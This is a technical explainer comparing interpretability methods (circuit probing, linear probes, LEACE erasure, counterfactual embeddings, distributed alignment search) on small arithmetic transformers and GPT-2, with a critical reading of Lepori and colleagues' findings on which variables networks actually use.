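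To test whether their probe could learn a task on its own, Cao and colleagues ran it on a BERT model with trained word embeddings but an encoder reset to random weights. They compared it with a probe that has one hidden layer. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task | Mask, trained BERT | Mask, random encoder | Hidden-layer probe, trained BERT | Hidden-layer probe, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
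| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 90.25 | 86.53 |
| Grammatical links between words | 86.86 | 54.31 | 76.65 | 54.09 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.94 | 68.09 | 84.80 | 69.35 |

According to the paper's summary, the mask scores higher on the trained model and lower on random ones. It does score higher on the trained model for all three tasks. But when only the encoder is random, it scores lower only for names, and when the embeddings are random too, it scores lower only for names and grammatical links. Still, the gap between the trained and random models is wider for the mask in every comparison, which supports the claim that the mask depends more on what the model has learned.

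The score of 87.53 for parts of speech on a random encoder is high for the same reason that the identity baseline is. Many words usually belong to one part of speech, so if an encoder preserves a word's identity, a probe can usually predict the part of speech from that alone.

Cao and colleagues also measured the number of bits needed to store each probe, excluding the head. A mask needs one bit per entry. For parts of speech and grammatical links, their probe did well with 72 bits, one for each large weight matrix in the encoder, while the hidden-layer probe's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. By the same count, a mask for the attention block in the a² + b network takes 512 bits. A linear probe with 113 labels would take between 14,577 and about 466,000 bits, depending on whether each number needs one bit or 32.

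### Does the search find a circuit or create one?

Fitting a mask to labels is itself training, and it can produce abilities that the network never had. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took small image classifiers with random weights and trained only a mask. The masked networks reached up to 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on a set of small photographs. Guessing gives 10% on both. When they also scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, the best scores with the original random weights were 97.8% and 76.3%. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

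In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) got similar results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A subnetwork they found inside a random network performed as well as a trained network of a smaller standard design. They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of performing well and there are S of them, the chance that none does is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows.

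Masks can do this in transformers as well. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied several masks to one set of random weights to make several different layers. With trained word embeddings, the resulting model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives a theoretical counterpart, in which pruning a large enough random transformer produces an approximation of a given smaller one. It warns against inferring a transformer's overall function from its individual components alone.

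None of these random networks recognised digits or translated sentences before masking. A mask trained on the labels of a² might likewise pick out neurons whose outputs group by a² only when the rest of the block is missing. In normal operation the whole block runs, so the later layers never receive the circuit's output on its own.

How much a mask can create depends on what it can delete. The digit classifier that Zhou and colleagues used has about 266,000 weights, each with its own mask entry, while the attention block in the a² + b network has 512 maskable neurons. Deleting whole neurons is also less powerful than deleting single weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that deleting neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is equivalent to training a linear model on random features, which cannot efficiently approximate even a single neuron of a common type.

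Only an experiment can show whether some mask happens to group the numbers by their squares, because counting the possible masks doesn't settle it. Specifying a division of 113 numbers into 56 pairs and one left over takes about 308 bits, and the mask has 512. There are therefore more masks than pairings, but most masks will produce no useful grouping.

The size penalty is a weak safeguard in this case. In the network trained on a² − b², the circuits for a² and −b² kept about 53% of the attention block's parameters, so they were hardly sparse. Better evidence comes from Lepori and colleagues' search for a + b and a − b in the same network. Training deleted every neuron and left the masks empty, so mask training can't create just any function. But both of those variables combine two tokens, and a function of one token, such as b², should be easier to create.

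Held-out pairs are a weak safeguard too, because, as with the linear probe, every value of b also appears in the training data.

Searching for a² at different points in the network's training is a stronger test of whether mask training could build a squaring circuit out of unrelated weights. If it could, it should succeed near the beginning, when the weights are still close to random. Instead, circuit probing's accuracy on a² rose gradually as the network learned. A finished network's weights have more structure, which a mask might exploit to create a function the network never computes. The search for b² in the finished network tests this possibility, since it uses the same weights and a variable of the same form. Its score was close to the identity baseline.

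Ablation also addresses the objection, by testing whether deleting the selected neurons harms the full network. To interpret the damage, researchers need to know how much harm deleting any set of neurons of that size would do. In language models, Lepori and colleagues compared the damage with that from deleting five random sets of neurons outside the circuit, each as large as the circuit. This comparison isn't possible in the a² − b² network, because its circuits take up more than half of the block and leave too few neurons outside them to form a set of equal size.

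## What did circuit probing find, and what explains the difference from linear probing?

In the a² + b network, circuit probing's accuracy on a² rose steadily during training and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, well before the network's accuracy on new pairs neared 100% at epoch 17,500. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the squaring circuit forms gradually and is largely in place before the network's answers show it. Nanda and colleagues had seen similar gradual growth in their addition network, but they first had to work out its whole algorithm, while circuit probing required only a guess at one variable. A linear probe would have missed the growth because it read a² perfectly almost from the start.

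On b² in the finished network, circuit probing scored 54.9% and the linear probe scored 100%. This difference of about 45 percentage points is a *selectivity gap*, the difference between two methods' accuracies on a variable the network does not use. Lepori and colleagues take it as evidence that circuit probing is more faithful to the network's computation. They may well be right, but the two methods differ in several ways, any of which could contribute to the gap.

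### How far 54.9% is from the identity baseline

The score is easier to interpret as a count of values of b. Each of the 113 values occurs in about 75 test pairs, so 54.9% is equivalent to labelling 62 values correctly. The identity baseline labels about 58 correctly, 57 because they have a reference vector and one by chance, so the circuit for b² did better by about four values. For a², a score of 90% is equivalent to labelling the 57 values with a reference vector and about 45 of the other 56 correctly. At 99%, the classifier labels 55 of those 56 correctly.

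Four values provide little evidence. Lepori and colleagues give the score without a margin of error, and another random draw of reference vectors might change it. The vector at P depends on a as well as b, so the classifier may also mislabel some values that have a reference vector and correctly label more of the others, which the count of 62 might not show.

Separate accuracy scores for values with and without a reference vector would help here. If the circuit only passes on the identity of b, accuracy should be near 100% on values with a reference vector and near 2% on the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which examines methods for finding circuits in language models, similarly notes that a good average match between a circuit and the full model can hide failures on individual inputs.

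### What produces the gap

Both scores are close to what each method should give for a block that only passes on the identity of b, so most of the gap comes from how the methods treat a token's identity. It remains to explain which part of circuit probing makes it so much stricter than linear probing.

Where each method reads the network makes no difference, since linear probes score about the same on the attention block's output as on the residual stream. The scores have to be similar because the stream at P starts as the embedding of P, which is the same for every input. The stream after the block is therefore the block's output shifted by the same vector for every input, and a linear probe can cancel that shift by changing its offsets.

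The training objective is a more plausible explanation. To test this, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear map with circuit probing's loss. The map turned each activation vector into a new one with 113 entries, which they scored with the same one-example-per-label classifier. This *contrastive linear probe* did fairly poorly overall. It separated relevant from irrelevant variables in two other arithmetic networks, but not in the a² + b network. They conclude that the loss alone can't explain circuit probing's success.

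That conclusion holds, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what a linear map could achieve. If the network stores numbers as waves, a map that keeps only the cosines would send 20 and 93 to the same point and should do very well on this test. Training may not find such a map, because the loss is already low when 20 and 93 form two separate tight clusters. The contrastive probe may therefore have scored poorly because it is hard to train.

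The classifier contributes more visibly to the gap, because the linear probe trains on every value of b, while circuit probing's classifier has no example for 56 of them. If the researchers had kept one example for each value, a circuit that only passes on the identity of b would score near 100%, and the gap would almost disappear. The test described earlier, which holds out half the values of b, would similarly require a linear probe to classify values it wasn't trained on.

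The classifier is strict only if 20 and 93 remain apart in the circuit's output, and here the limits of the mask matter. Suppose the block passes on b as sines and cosines of equal strength, and the mask has removed everything about a. At frequency k, the squared distance between the outputs for b and c is then

2 − 2cos(2πk(b − c)/113)

which depends only on the difference between the two numbers. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in use, the squared distance between 20 and 93 adds up to 11.9. The average for two different numbers is 10.1. So a classifier with a reference vector for 20 has no reason to give 93 the same label. Without the sines the distance would be zero, but a mask can drop them only if some neurons carry cosines alone.

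This calculation assumes a wave code that nobody has confirmed in the a² + b network. If the assumption is right, it explains how the same activations can give 100% with one method and about 50% with the other. It might also explain the four extra values, because some neurons probably carry a little more cosine than sine, and a mask that kept those neurons would bring 93 slightly closer to 20.

Two further measurements would show how much of the gap comes from the mask and how much from the classifier, but Lepori and colleagues report neither for b².

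| Method of reading b² | Whole output of the attention block | Output of the b² circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained on all values of b | 100% | not reported |
| Nearest neighbour, one example per square | not reported | 54.9% |

The more important omission is the nearest-neighbour score before masking. The block's full output contains contributions from both a and b, so a reference vector with the right b may be farther away than one with a similar a. If the score on b² before masking were well below 50%, the mask would have isolated b, although without grouping it by square. If the score were already about 55%, the mask would have achieved nothing. The score before masking is also missing for a², where it would show whether the grouping was hidden in the full output or already clear without the search.

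A linear probe on the masked output would also be useful. It would probably score near 100%, because a circuit that identifies most of the 57 reference values must still carry b in some form. If so, whether the circuit appears to contain b² would depend only on which classifier is used, and that would account for the whole gap.

### Where the methods agree

For a² − b², which a network could also compute as (a + b)(a − b), circuit probing and the two kinds of ordinary probe gave almost the same scores. Lepori and colleagues trained this network on 60% of the pairs and measured these accuracies at the attention block:

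| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

They conclude that the network squares both numbers and subtracts. Circuit probing's scores are good evidence for the squares, since 99% is far above the 50% that the identities of a and b would give. The linear probe's scores are much weaker evidence, because a linear probe could read a² and −b² in any network that brings a and b to P in a suitable form, even one that goes on to multiply a + b by a − b. It also can't reliably read a + b until a nonlinear part of the network has combined the two tokens, which might happen later, in the MLP. The linear probe agrees with circuit probing here, but it might have given the same four scores if the network had used the other algorithm.

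Another reason the nonlinear probe's failure on a + b is hard to interpret is that its low score doesn't measure how much information about the sum the activations contain. The probe recovered a² and b² perfectly, and these squares determine a and b up to their signs, which leaves at most four possible sums. Picking one of them at random would be right about a quarter of the time, but the probe scored 1% on the sum. It evidently failed to learn a relationship that the activations contain, perhaps because modular addition is hard to learn from a limited set of pairs.

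Lepori and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't involve probes. They took the network trained on a² − b² and trained it further, once on a² alone and once on a + b. It learned a² faster than a network that started from random weights did, and a + b more slowly. We would expect this if the first round of training had taught it to square numbers. This evidence is indirect, since slow learning of a + b could have other causes, but the slow learning would be surprising if the network already computed a + b.

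All the methods did worse on the squares in the MLP than in the attention block, so Lepori and colleagues place the squaring there, in the attention block. If the embeddings already contain waves in n², as suggested earlier, the attention block may only have to pass those on and leave out the parts that distinguish 20 from 93. It would still compute a² in the sense used here.

### A network with two tasks

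The linear probe was more selective in another network, which Lepori and colleagues trained on inputs with a task token followed by three numbers, a, b and c, each between 0 and 112. The answer to Task 1 depends on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and the answer to Task 2 depends on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. The remainder that only one task uses is that task's *free variable*, so it is b modulo 31 for Task 1 and c modulo 23 for Task 2.

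In the attention block, all three methods read with high accuracy the variables that the current task requires. These variables are harder for circuit probing to read than squares are, because three to five numbers share each remainder. If the block only passed on the identities of the numbers, circuit probing would score between about 20% and 27%. Circuit probing and linear probing found no evidence of the variable that the current task ignores, such as the remainder of c during Task 1, but the nonlinear probe read it with high accuracy.

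A linear probe can read b² in one network but not the remainder of c in another, although both are functions of a single input token and neither helps compute the answer. The likely reason is that the first network computes a² + b, so it needs b at the position where it answers, and b² becomes readable as a side effect. In the second network, Task 1 does not depend on c, and the task token allows the heads to give c little weight. Enough of c still reached the last position for a nonlinear probe to recover the remainder, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. Linear probes are therefore most likely to mislead when the variable is an unneeded function of an input that the network needs.

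When a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the variable it reads can still be one the network computes. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) describes a transformer whose task involves two known intermediate values. When the researchers trained the whole network at once, linear probes could not predict either value from any layer. Their lowest errors were 52% for one value and 93% for the other. The researchers then used a small neural network as a probe, and they argue that such probes can help identify what each layer does. In such a case, the network may well compute the values in a nonlinear format. Only an intervention can determine whether it does or whether the probe is reading information left over from an input the network ignores.

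Lepori and colleagues used the two-task network to ask whether the circuits are modular, in the sense that deleting one leaves other computations working. They searched for circuits separately on each task, deleted each circuit, and measured accuracy on both tasks:

| Deleted circuit | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Free variable of Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
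| Shared variable, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Free variable of Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Deleting a circuit for the shared variable ruined accuracy on both tasks, as expected if both rely on it. Deleting a circuit for a free variable ruined accuracy on its own task but left some on the other. This is stronger evidence than a single harmful deletion, because each task lost the most accuracy when its own circuit was deleted. If Task 1 were simply more fragile, it would have lost more accuracy than Task 2 whichever free variable's circuit was deleted. Lepori and colleagues report no deletions of random circuits for this network, but comparing the tasks provides part of the same control.

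Still, at accuracies of 28.1% and 48%, performance is far from intact. The two free-variable circuits overlap almost completely in the linear map that combines the heads' results and are mostly distinct in the map that produces queries, keys and values. After seeing this overlap, Lepori and colleagues chose to delete neurons only in the latter map. In that map, one head does much of the computation for Task 1's free variable and another does much of it for Task 2's, but both circuits extend into other heads. The network's machinery for the two variables is therefore only partly separate.

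### Singular and plural in GPT-2

The original GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, and nobody can write down its full algorithm in advance. Lepori and colleagues chose a variable it should need, whether a noun is singular or plural. After "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", the next verb should be "are", because it has to agree with "farmers" and not with the nearer noun "driver". Reflexive pronouns must also agree with the right noun, so "the consultants" requires "themselves" even when a singular noun comes between them.

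The researchers trained masks on 2,000 sentence openings for each kind of agreement, using the vector at the last word. They then deleted each circuit and checked on new openings whether the model still gave the right form a higher score than the wrong one. For verbs they compared "is" with "are", and for reflexives they compared "himself" or "herself" with "themselves". The training sentences had one distracting noun, but some test sentences had two.

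In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, deleting the circuit in the layer 6 attention block lowered accuracy the most for both kinds of agreement. Accuracy fell substantially on sentences with one distracting noun and on those with two. Deleting random circuits of the same size from the same block did not cause similar drops. This is much better evidence than the deletions in the a² − b² network, which had no random deletions for comparison.

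The model also continued to produce sensible text without the circuit. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the original model ranked "were" near the top of its predictions, with "are" and "have" among the first 15. Without the circuit, it ranked "was" and "is" above "were", and "are" and "have" were no longer among the first 15. Most of its other predictions were still the kinds of words that could follow the phrase.

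The circuits for verbs and reflexives hardly overlap, even though they lie in the same block and both track the number of a noun. Lepori and colleagues found this surprising. The low overlap suggests that GPT-2 Small has no single circuit that determines the relevant noun's number for every later use, but it could also arise if the two searches picked different neurons from a redundant set.

Another search found where the model first computes whether a noun is singular or plural. The researchers trained a mask at the position of the distracting noun, then tested whether deleting the resulting circuit affected the verb's agreement with the subject. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit was in the MLP of layer 0, and deleting it reduced agreement nearly to chance. Deleting random circuits of equal size had no such effect. Because the search used the distracting noun and the test depended on the subject,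 the mask can't have picked out only neurons specific to the distracting noun's position. The circuit seems to compute number for nouns in general.

Linear probes would not have pointed to these blocks, because they could read the noun's number early in both GPT-2 models and stayed at their maximum accuracy through the later layers. The models probably do use the noun's number, so the probes' success is not misleading in the way it is for b².

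Lepori and colleagues, however, overinterpret circuit probing's accuracy scores in GPT-2 Small, which rise in every MLP after layer 6. They suggest that information about the subject becomes available at the last word only after that layer, but their linear probes detect it there earlier. The rise is better evidence that the information changes format, after which a mask can find neurons that group the sentences by number.

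Results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, were mixed. For reflexives, deleting a circuit in the attention block of layer 7 did the most damage, and deleting random circuits again did little. For verbs, no deletion caused a substantial drop in performance, though deletions in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 caused small ones. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may perform the same computation, so the model can do without any one of them. A method that searches and deletes one block at a time could easily miss this redundancy. Deleting circuits from several blocks together would test the suggestion.

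### Deleting the circuit for b²

In the a² + b network, deleting the circuit that the search returned for b² destroyed the network's performance, just as deleting the circuit for a² did. Because b² plays no part in the network's task, harm from deleting a variable's circuit doesn't show that the network uses that variable.

Lepori and colleagues reply that the accuracy score had already shown that this circuit does not compute b², so the effect of deleting it is hard to predict. That is reasonable, but a score near the identity baseline also suggests that the "b² circuit", named for the variable the researchers searched for, is probably closer to a circuit for b. The network needs b to answer, so removing this circuit should seriously harm its performance.

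The reply preserves the conclusion about b², but it weakens deletion as evidence for a². Deletion gave the same result for a variable the network uses and for one it doesn't, so only the accuracy scores distinguish the two. Deletion can show that a set of neurons matters, but not that it matters because of the variable in the label.

The size of the accuracy drop also doesn't show whether the deletion removed one variable precisely or broke the network more generally. Suppose an ideal deletion in the a² + b network replaced a² with a constant s and left everything else working. The network would answer s + b, which is correct only when a² equals s, or for at most 2 pairs in 113 (1.8%). A network damaged so badly that it answered at random would be right 0.9% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the a² − b² network, where accuracy fell from 100% to 0.8% when the circuit for a² was deleted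 and to 0.9% when the circuit for −b² was deleted.

Lepori and colleagues report only accuracy, but the wrong answers would be more informative. If a deletion removes only a², raising b by 1 should still raise the answer by 1 modulo 113. If it removes only b, the answer should still depend on a². The same deletions would provide the data to test this.

A failed search does not rule out a computation, so the circuit probing paper's ethics statement warns against relying on the method alone to check real systems for social biases. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the search failed to identify a circuit for verb agreement. The evidence that b² goes unused is stronger because the network tested is small, its task does not require b², and other causal tests point the same way. Circuit probing's score of 54.9% would not be enough by itself.

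### Later work on learned masks

No independent replication of the b² comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. Researchers have continued to train masks on frozen networks, but often with an objective that doesn't involve a hypothesised variable. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, for example, trains its mask so that the remaining subnetwork performs the model's task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of units that the mask keeps. This method selects far smaller circuits than ranking units by their estimated effect on the loss does. Such a search can find a small working part of a network without a guess about what it computes. Researchers then have to interpret that part, whereas circuit probing starts from an interpretation and tests it.

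Newer evidence also supports training a mask to find important components. *S^3martCirc* (2026) compares its learned masks with methods that assess components one at a time and can therefore miss interactions. In one test, a language model has to name the person who receives something in a sentence. Deleting the 35 components that the mask selected in a Llama model reduced accuracy by 69%, while deleting those selected by a competing method, about 48 on average, reduced it by less than 6%. The paper also finds that masking alone is not enough and that adding information about what components do improves the selection. But it measures success mainly by the damage from deletion, and the b² circuit shows that a damaging deletion need not identify a computation.

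*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained language models could perform their attributed tasks without the rest of the model. To pass one of the tests, a circuit had to do at least as well as the full model on half of the inputs. None of the circuits passed this test, and all but one were much worse than the full model. The paper suggests that this may be because the circuits make up only a small proportion of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which many published circuits failed strict tests of whether they are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

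Circuit probing does not test whether a circuit is sufficient. The classifier examines the circuit's output directly, and the deletion test removes the circuit, so the rest of the network never has to compute an answer from the circuit alone. The a² + b network would allow a simple test of sufficiency. A researcher could keep the circuits that the search returned for a² and b², delete every other neuron in the attention block, and let the MLP finish the calculation. If the first circuit supplies a² and the second supplies b, the network should still give mostly correct answers.

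## Can other interventions tell used variables from merely decodable ones?

Deleting the circuit found by searching for either a² or b² ruined the a² + b network's answers. Lepori and colleagues also tried three interventions on the activations at P. Amnesic probing erases everything a linear probe could decode about a variable. The counterfactual embeddings method alters an activation vector until a probe decodes a different value from it. Distributed alignment search replaces part of one input's activation vector with the same part of another's.

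The a² − b² network allows a comparison of all three, because the evidence from probes and from further training suggests that it squares both numbers and doesn't compute a + b or a − b. After the attention block, the interventions gave these results:

| Intervention | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesic probing: answers still correct | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Counterfactual embeddings, linear probe: outputs as predicted | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
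| Distributed alignment search: outputs as predicted | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

A low figure in the first row, or a high figure in either of the other two, suggests that the network uses the variable. Only distributed alignment search cleanly separates the squares from the alternatives.

### Erasing b² also damages b

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They reasoned that if a network uses a variable, its performance should fall once the variable is erased from its activations and can no longer be read. Lepori and colleagues erased variables with LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE fits a linear map with an offset that makes the average activation vector the same for every value of the variable, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Each score of a linear probe is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its average is then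 also the same for every value. Because the cross-entropy loss is convex, no linear probe can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations.

In the a² + b network, erasing a² cut accuracy to near zero at every stage of training. Erasing b² also cut accuracy throughout, though noticeably less by the end. But the network did not use b², and there is evidence that the squaring circuit formed gradually, so these drops do not show that the network used both variables from the start. Lepori and colleagues explain that a linear map can read both squares from the token identities, so erasing either square destroys the input.

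LEACE removes only part of the information about b, so "destroying" is a little too strong. In the earlier example with two neurons, neuron 1 was 0.5 for 20 and 93 and −0.5 for 2 and 111, while neuron 2 was 1 for 20 and 2 and −1 for 93 and 111. The average vectors for the two values of b² are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so LEACE sets neuron 1 to 0 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged. The neurons still separate 20 from 93 but no longer separate 20 from 2. A network that needs b will now make mistakes, even if it never used b².

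If the network learns to store b as sines and cosines, that might explain why erasing b² does less harm by the end of training. At the start, when the embeddings are linearly independent, the average vectors for the 57 values of b² can differ along as many as 56 of the 128 dimensions, and erasure removes all the dimensions along which they differ. If the finished network stores b as sines and cosines at six frequencies, erasure removes only the six cosines, because b and −b have the same square and their sines cancel in the average.

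The network could still get some answers right without those cosines. Nanda and colleagues found that their addition network scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves that peaks when c is a + b. If the a² + b network does the same with a² in place of a, each wave can be split into two terms, where w = 2πk/113:

cos(w(a² + b − c)) = cos(wb)·cos(w(c − a²)) + sin(wb)·sin(w(c − a²))

Erasing b² replaces cos(wb) with its average, which is 0, and keeps the second term. For the right answer, c = a² + b, the second term is sin²(wb), which is never negative, so the right answer still tends to score well, although another answer sometimes scores higher. Erasing a² removes both cos(wa²) and sin(wa²), which leaves nothing that favors the right answer. This explanation fits the pattern at the end of training, but it depends on the wave code, which is unconfirmed.

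### Erasing variables that a linear probe cannot read

In the a² − b² network, erasing either square reduced accuracy to 1.8%, the most that would remain after an ideal deletion. The linear probe scored 0% on both a + b and a − b, so there should have been almost nothing for LEACE to remove, yet accuracy fell from 100% to about 35%. Lepori and colleagues say this raises questions about using LEACE where linear probes perform poorly.

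Chance differences between the average vectors for different sums could explain much of the drop. Suppose the vector at P is a contribution from a plus one from b. Across all 12,769 pairs, each value of a + b occurs once with every a and once with every b, so every sum has the same average vector and LEACE would change nothing. But the researchers fitted LEACE to the test pairs, only about 45 per sum. Averages of 45 vectors differ slightly by chance, and 113 of them can differ along up to 112 directions. LEACE removes the directions it detects, along with any other information along them. Erasing a random labelling with 113 values would show how much of the damage comes from these chance differences.

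A scrambled-label control changed the conclusion of a study on language models. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that carried the identity of the named option while the model explained its answer. In the strongest case, the direction recovered the option with an R² of 0.95, and editing it had more effect than editing a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed this, because that direction had not been fitted in the same way.

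Amnesic probing also missed the partial separation between the circuits in the two-task network. Erasing Task 1's free variable left 2.2% accuracy on Task 1 and 2.9% on Task 2, and the other erasures were about as destructive. By contrast, deleting the circuit for the same variable had left 28.1% accuracy on Task 2. A likely reason is that the network never needs both b and c for the same answer, so it can carry b on Task 1 and c on Task 2 in the same directions of the residual stream. Erasing those directions would then harm both tasks. The mask that deletes a circuit acts inside the attention block, where different weights may still handle b and c.

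### Deleting one direction leaves the variable readable

A common and cheaper intervention deletes only the direction that the probe found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Researchers often take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the variable, and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both interpretations assume that the intervention removed the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered vectors.

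The experiments used four-layer networks of five types, including transformers and recurrent networks. The networks tracked whether the string so far contained an odd number of ones, how deeply brackets were nested, or the result of successive permutations of three objects. After the deletion, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs across all types and tasks. In a transformer trained on brackets, both probes scored 100%.

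Jiang illustrates the problem using a vector that stores a binary variable y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first entry, deleting its direction gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first entry and doesn't change if they read the second. The intervention leaves y in the vector in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

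The result also depends on which of several equally accurate probes the researcher trains. A probe that weights both entries equally has the direction (1, 1)/√2. Deleting that direction from (y, y) gives (0, 0), which removes y completely. LEACE would do the same, since the average vectors for the two values of y differ only along that direction.

Jiang found that deleting random directions along which the activations varied about as much had almost no effect, so a large drop does show that the networks were sensitive to the probe's direction in particular. It does not by itself show that they depended on the variable the probe reads.

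To remove the variable itself, Jiang repeatedly trained a new probe and deleted its direction, stopping when no probe did better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On parity and permutations, this made the network lose between 78% and 98% of its above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. Jiang contrasts the large losses with drops of 0% to 4.9% after deleting a single direction. That contrast may be weaker than the main text suggests, because an appendix gives single-direction drops for parity of 19% in one type of network and 32% in another.

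The size of the deleted subspace also matters. On the bracket task, 100 directions make up most of a 128-dimensional layer, and deleting that many at random reduced the transformer's performance by 59%. Deleting 32 directions gives a clearer comparison, because performance fell by 83% for the probe's subspace and 4% for a random one. In pretrained models with 768 dimensions, deleting up to 256 directions reduced performance on parity by 71% and 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. However, only 4 of 16 runs on the two tasks reduced decoding of the variable to chance.

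In one small network, unlike the rest, deleting 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still solved the task. So a network can perform just as well when a linear probe at a layer cannot read a variable that the network must output, perhaps because the information survives in a nonlinear form.

Jiang's correction doesn't solve the problem with b². The variables in these experiments were the answers the networks had learned to give, so none was decodable but unused. LEACE already makes b² completely unreadable to linear probes, but it still damages b. Random subspaces are a poor control for that damage because they don't target b. A better control would erase a function of b that pairs up the 113 numbers at random instead of by their squares. If erasing that function does at least as much harm, the harm from erasing b² isn't evidence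 that the network uses b² in particular.

### Changing a vector until the probe changes its answer

Counterfactual embeddings, which Tucker, Qian and Levy introduced in 2021, try to change a variable instead of removing it. The researcher freezes a trained probe and adjusts the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe outputs a chosen new value. The network then continues from the altered vector. If the probe reads a² from the same features as the network does, changing the probe's output from 61 to 9 should also change the network's answer to the one for a² = 9.

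In the a² − b² network, Lepori and colleagues could fool the linear probes on every input, even the probes for a + b and a − b, which had been unable to read those variables. Yet the network produced the predicted answer only about 1% of the time, roughly chance. The method therefore found no evidence that the network uses a² and b², although it does.

The wave code shows how this can happen. With p = 7 and a single frequency, b = 5 has a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of −0.975. A probe that ignores the sine correctly reports that b² mod 7 is 4. To make the probe report 1, gradient descent moves the cosine towards 0.623 and leaves the sine unchanged. The number with the closest encoding is 6, which has that cosine but a sine of −0.782. At a second frequency, k = 2, the mismatch is much larger, because the sine stays at 0.434 while 6 requires −0.975. The altered vector does not encode any number,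 and the network was never trained to handle it.

Results from the two-task network support this explanation. Lepori and colleagues altered vectors to fool nonlinear probes, including probes for the variable the current task ignores. Changing the ignored variable should not have affected the answers, but only about 2% stayed the same. Changing the variables the network needs produced the predicted answers no more often. They conclude that the altered vectors are adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a particular classifier, and carry little information about what the network uses.

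### Swapping a subspace between inputs

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this problem by taking the new value from a real input. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, written as a causal graph, and searches for a part of the activation vector that behaves like one variable in that graph.

Suppose the variable is a² in the a² + b network. The researcher runs the network on a base input, such as a = 20 and b = 50, and on a source input, such as a = 3 and b = 70. A rotation R expresses both activation vectors in new coordinates. The researcher copies some of these coordinates from the source into the base and rotates the result back:

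h_new = Rᵀ(S·R·h_source + (I − S)·R·h_base)

I is the identity matrix, and S is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each coordinate to copy and 0 for the rest. If the copied coordinates carry only a², the network should answer 9 + 50 = 59. Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts R to make the predicted answers more likely over many such pairs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. The version Lepori and colleagues used also learns how many coordinates to copy.

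Like a linear probe, this method is restricted to linear features, but it tests how a direction affects the network's later computation. A direction from which a probe can read b² passes only if copying it changes the network's answer to match the copied value of b².

The method agreed with circuit probing on the arithmetic networks. In the attention block of the two-task network, it scored 93% or 94% on every variable that the current task needs. In the a² + b network, the role of a² grew during training, and b² never gained a role. After the MLP, scores for all the variables in the a² − b² and two-task networks fell to 4% or less, presumably because the network had already combined the variables into its answer.

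The result for b² is hard to interpret because Lepori and colleagues don't say which causal graph they used for it. The obvious graph for a² + b doesn't contain b², so it predicts nothing about swapping b². They give this reason for not testing the irrelevant variables in the two-task network. A graph in which b affects the answer only through b² can't perform the task, because b² doesn't distinguish b from −b. The network would fail to match that graph no matter what it computed.

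One workable graph splits b into its square and its sign, with 1 to 56 counted as positive and 57 to 112 as negative. The answer is then a² plus the root of b² that has the right sign. If the base has b = 50 and the source has b = 93, swapping only the square should give the positive root of 61, which is 20. With a = 20, the network should answer 61 + 20 = 81. But a network that carries only b could match this graph about half the time, because copying everything about b from the source gives the right answer whenever the two signs agree. As with circuit probing, a score of about 50% would be no evidence that the network uses b², so it matters what score "never" refers to.

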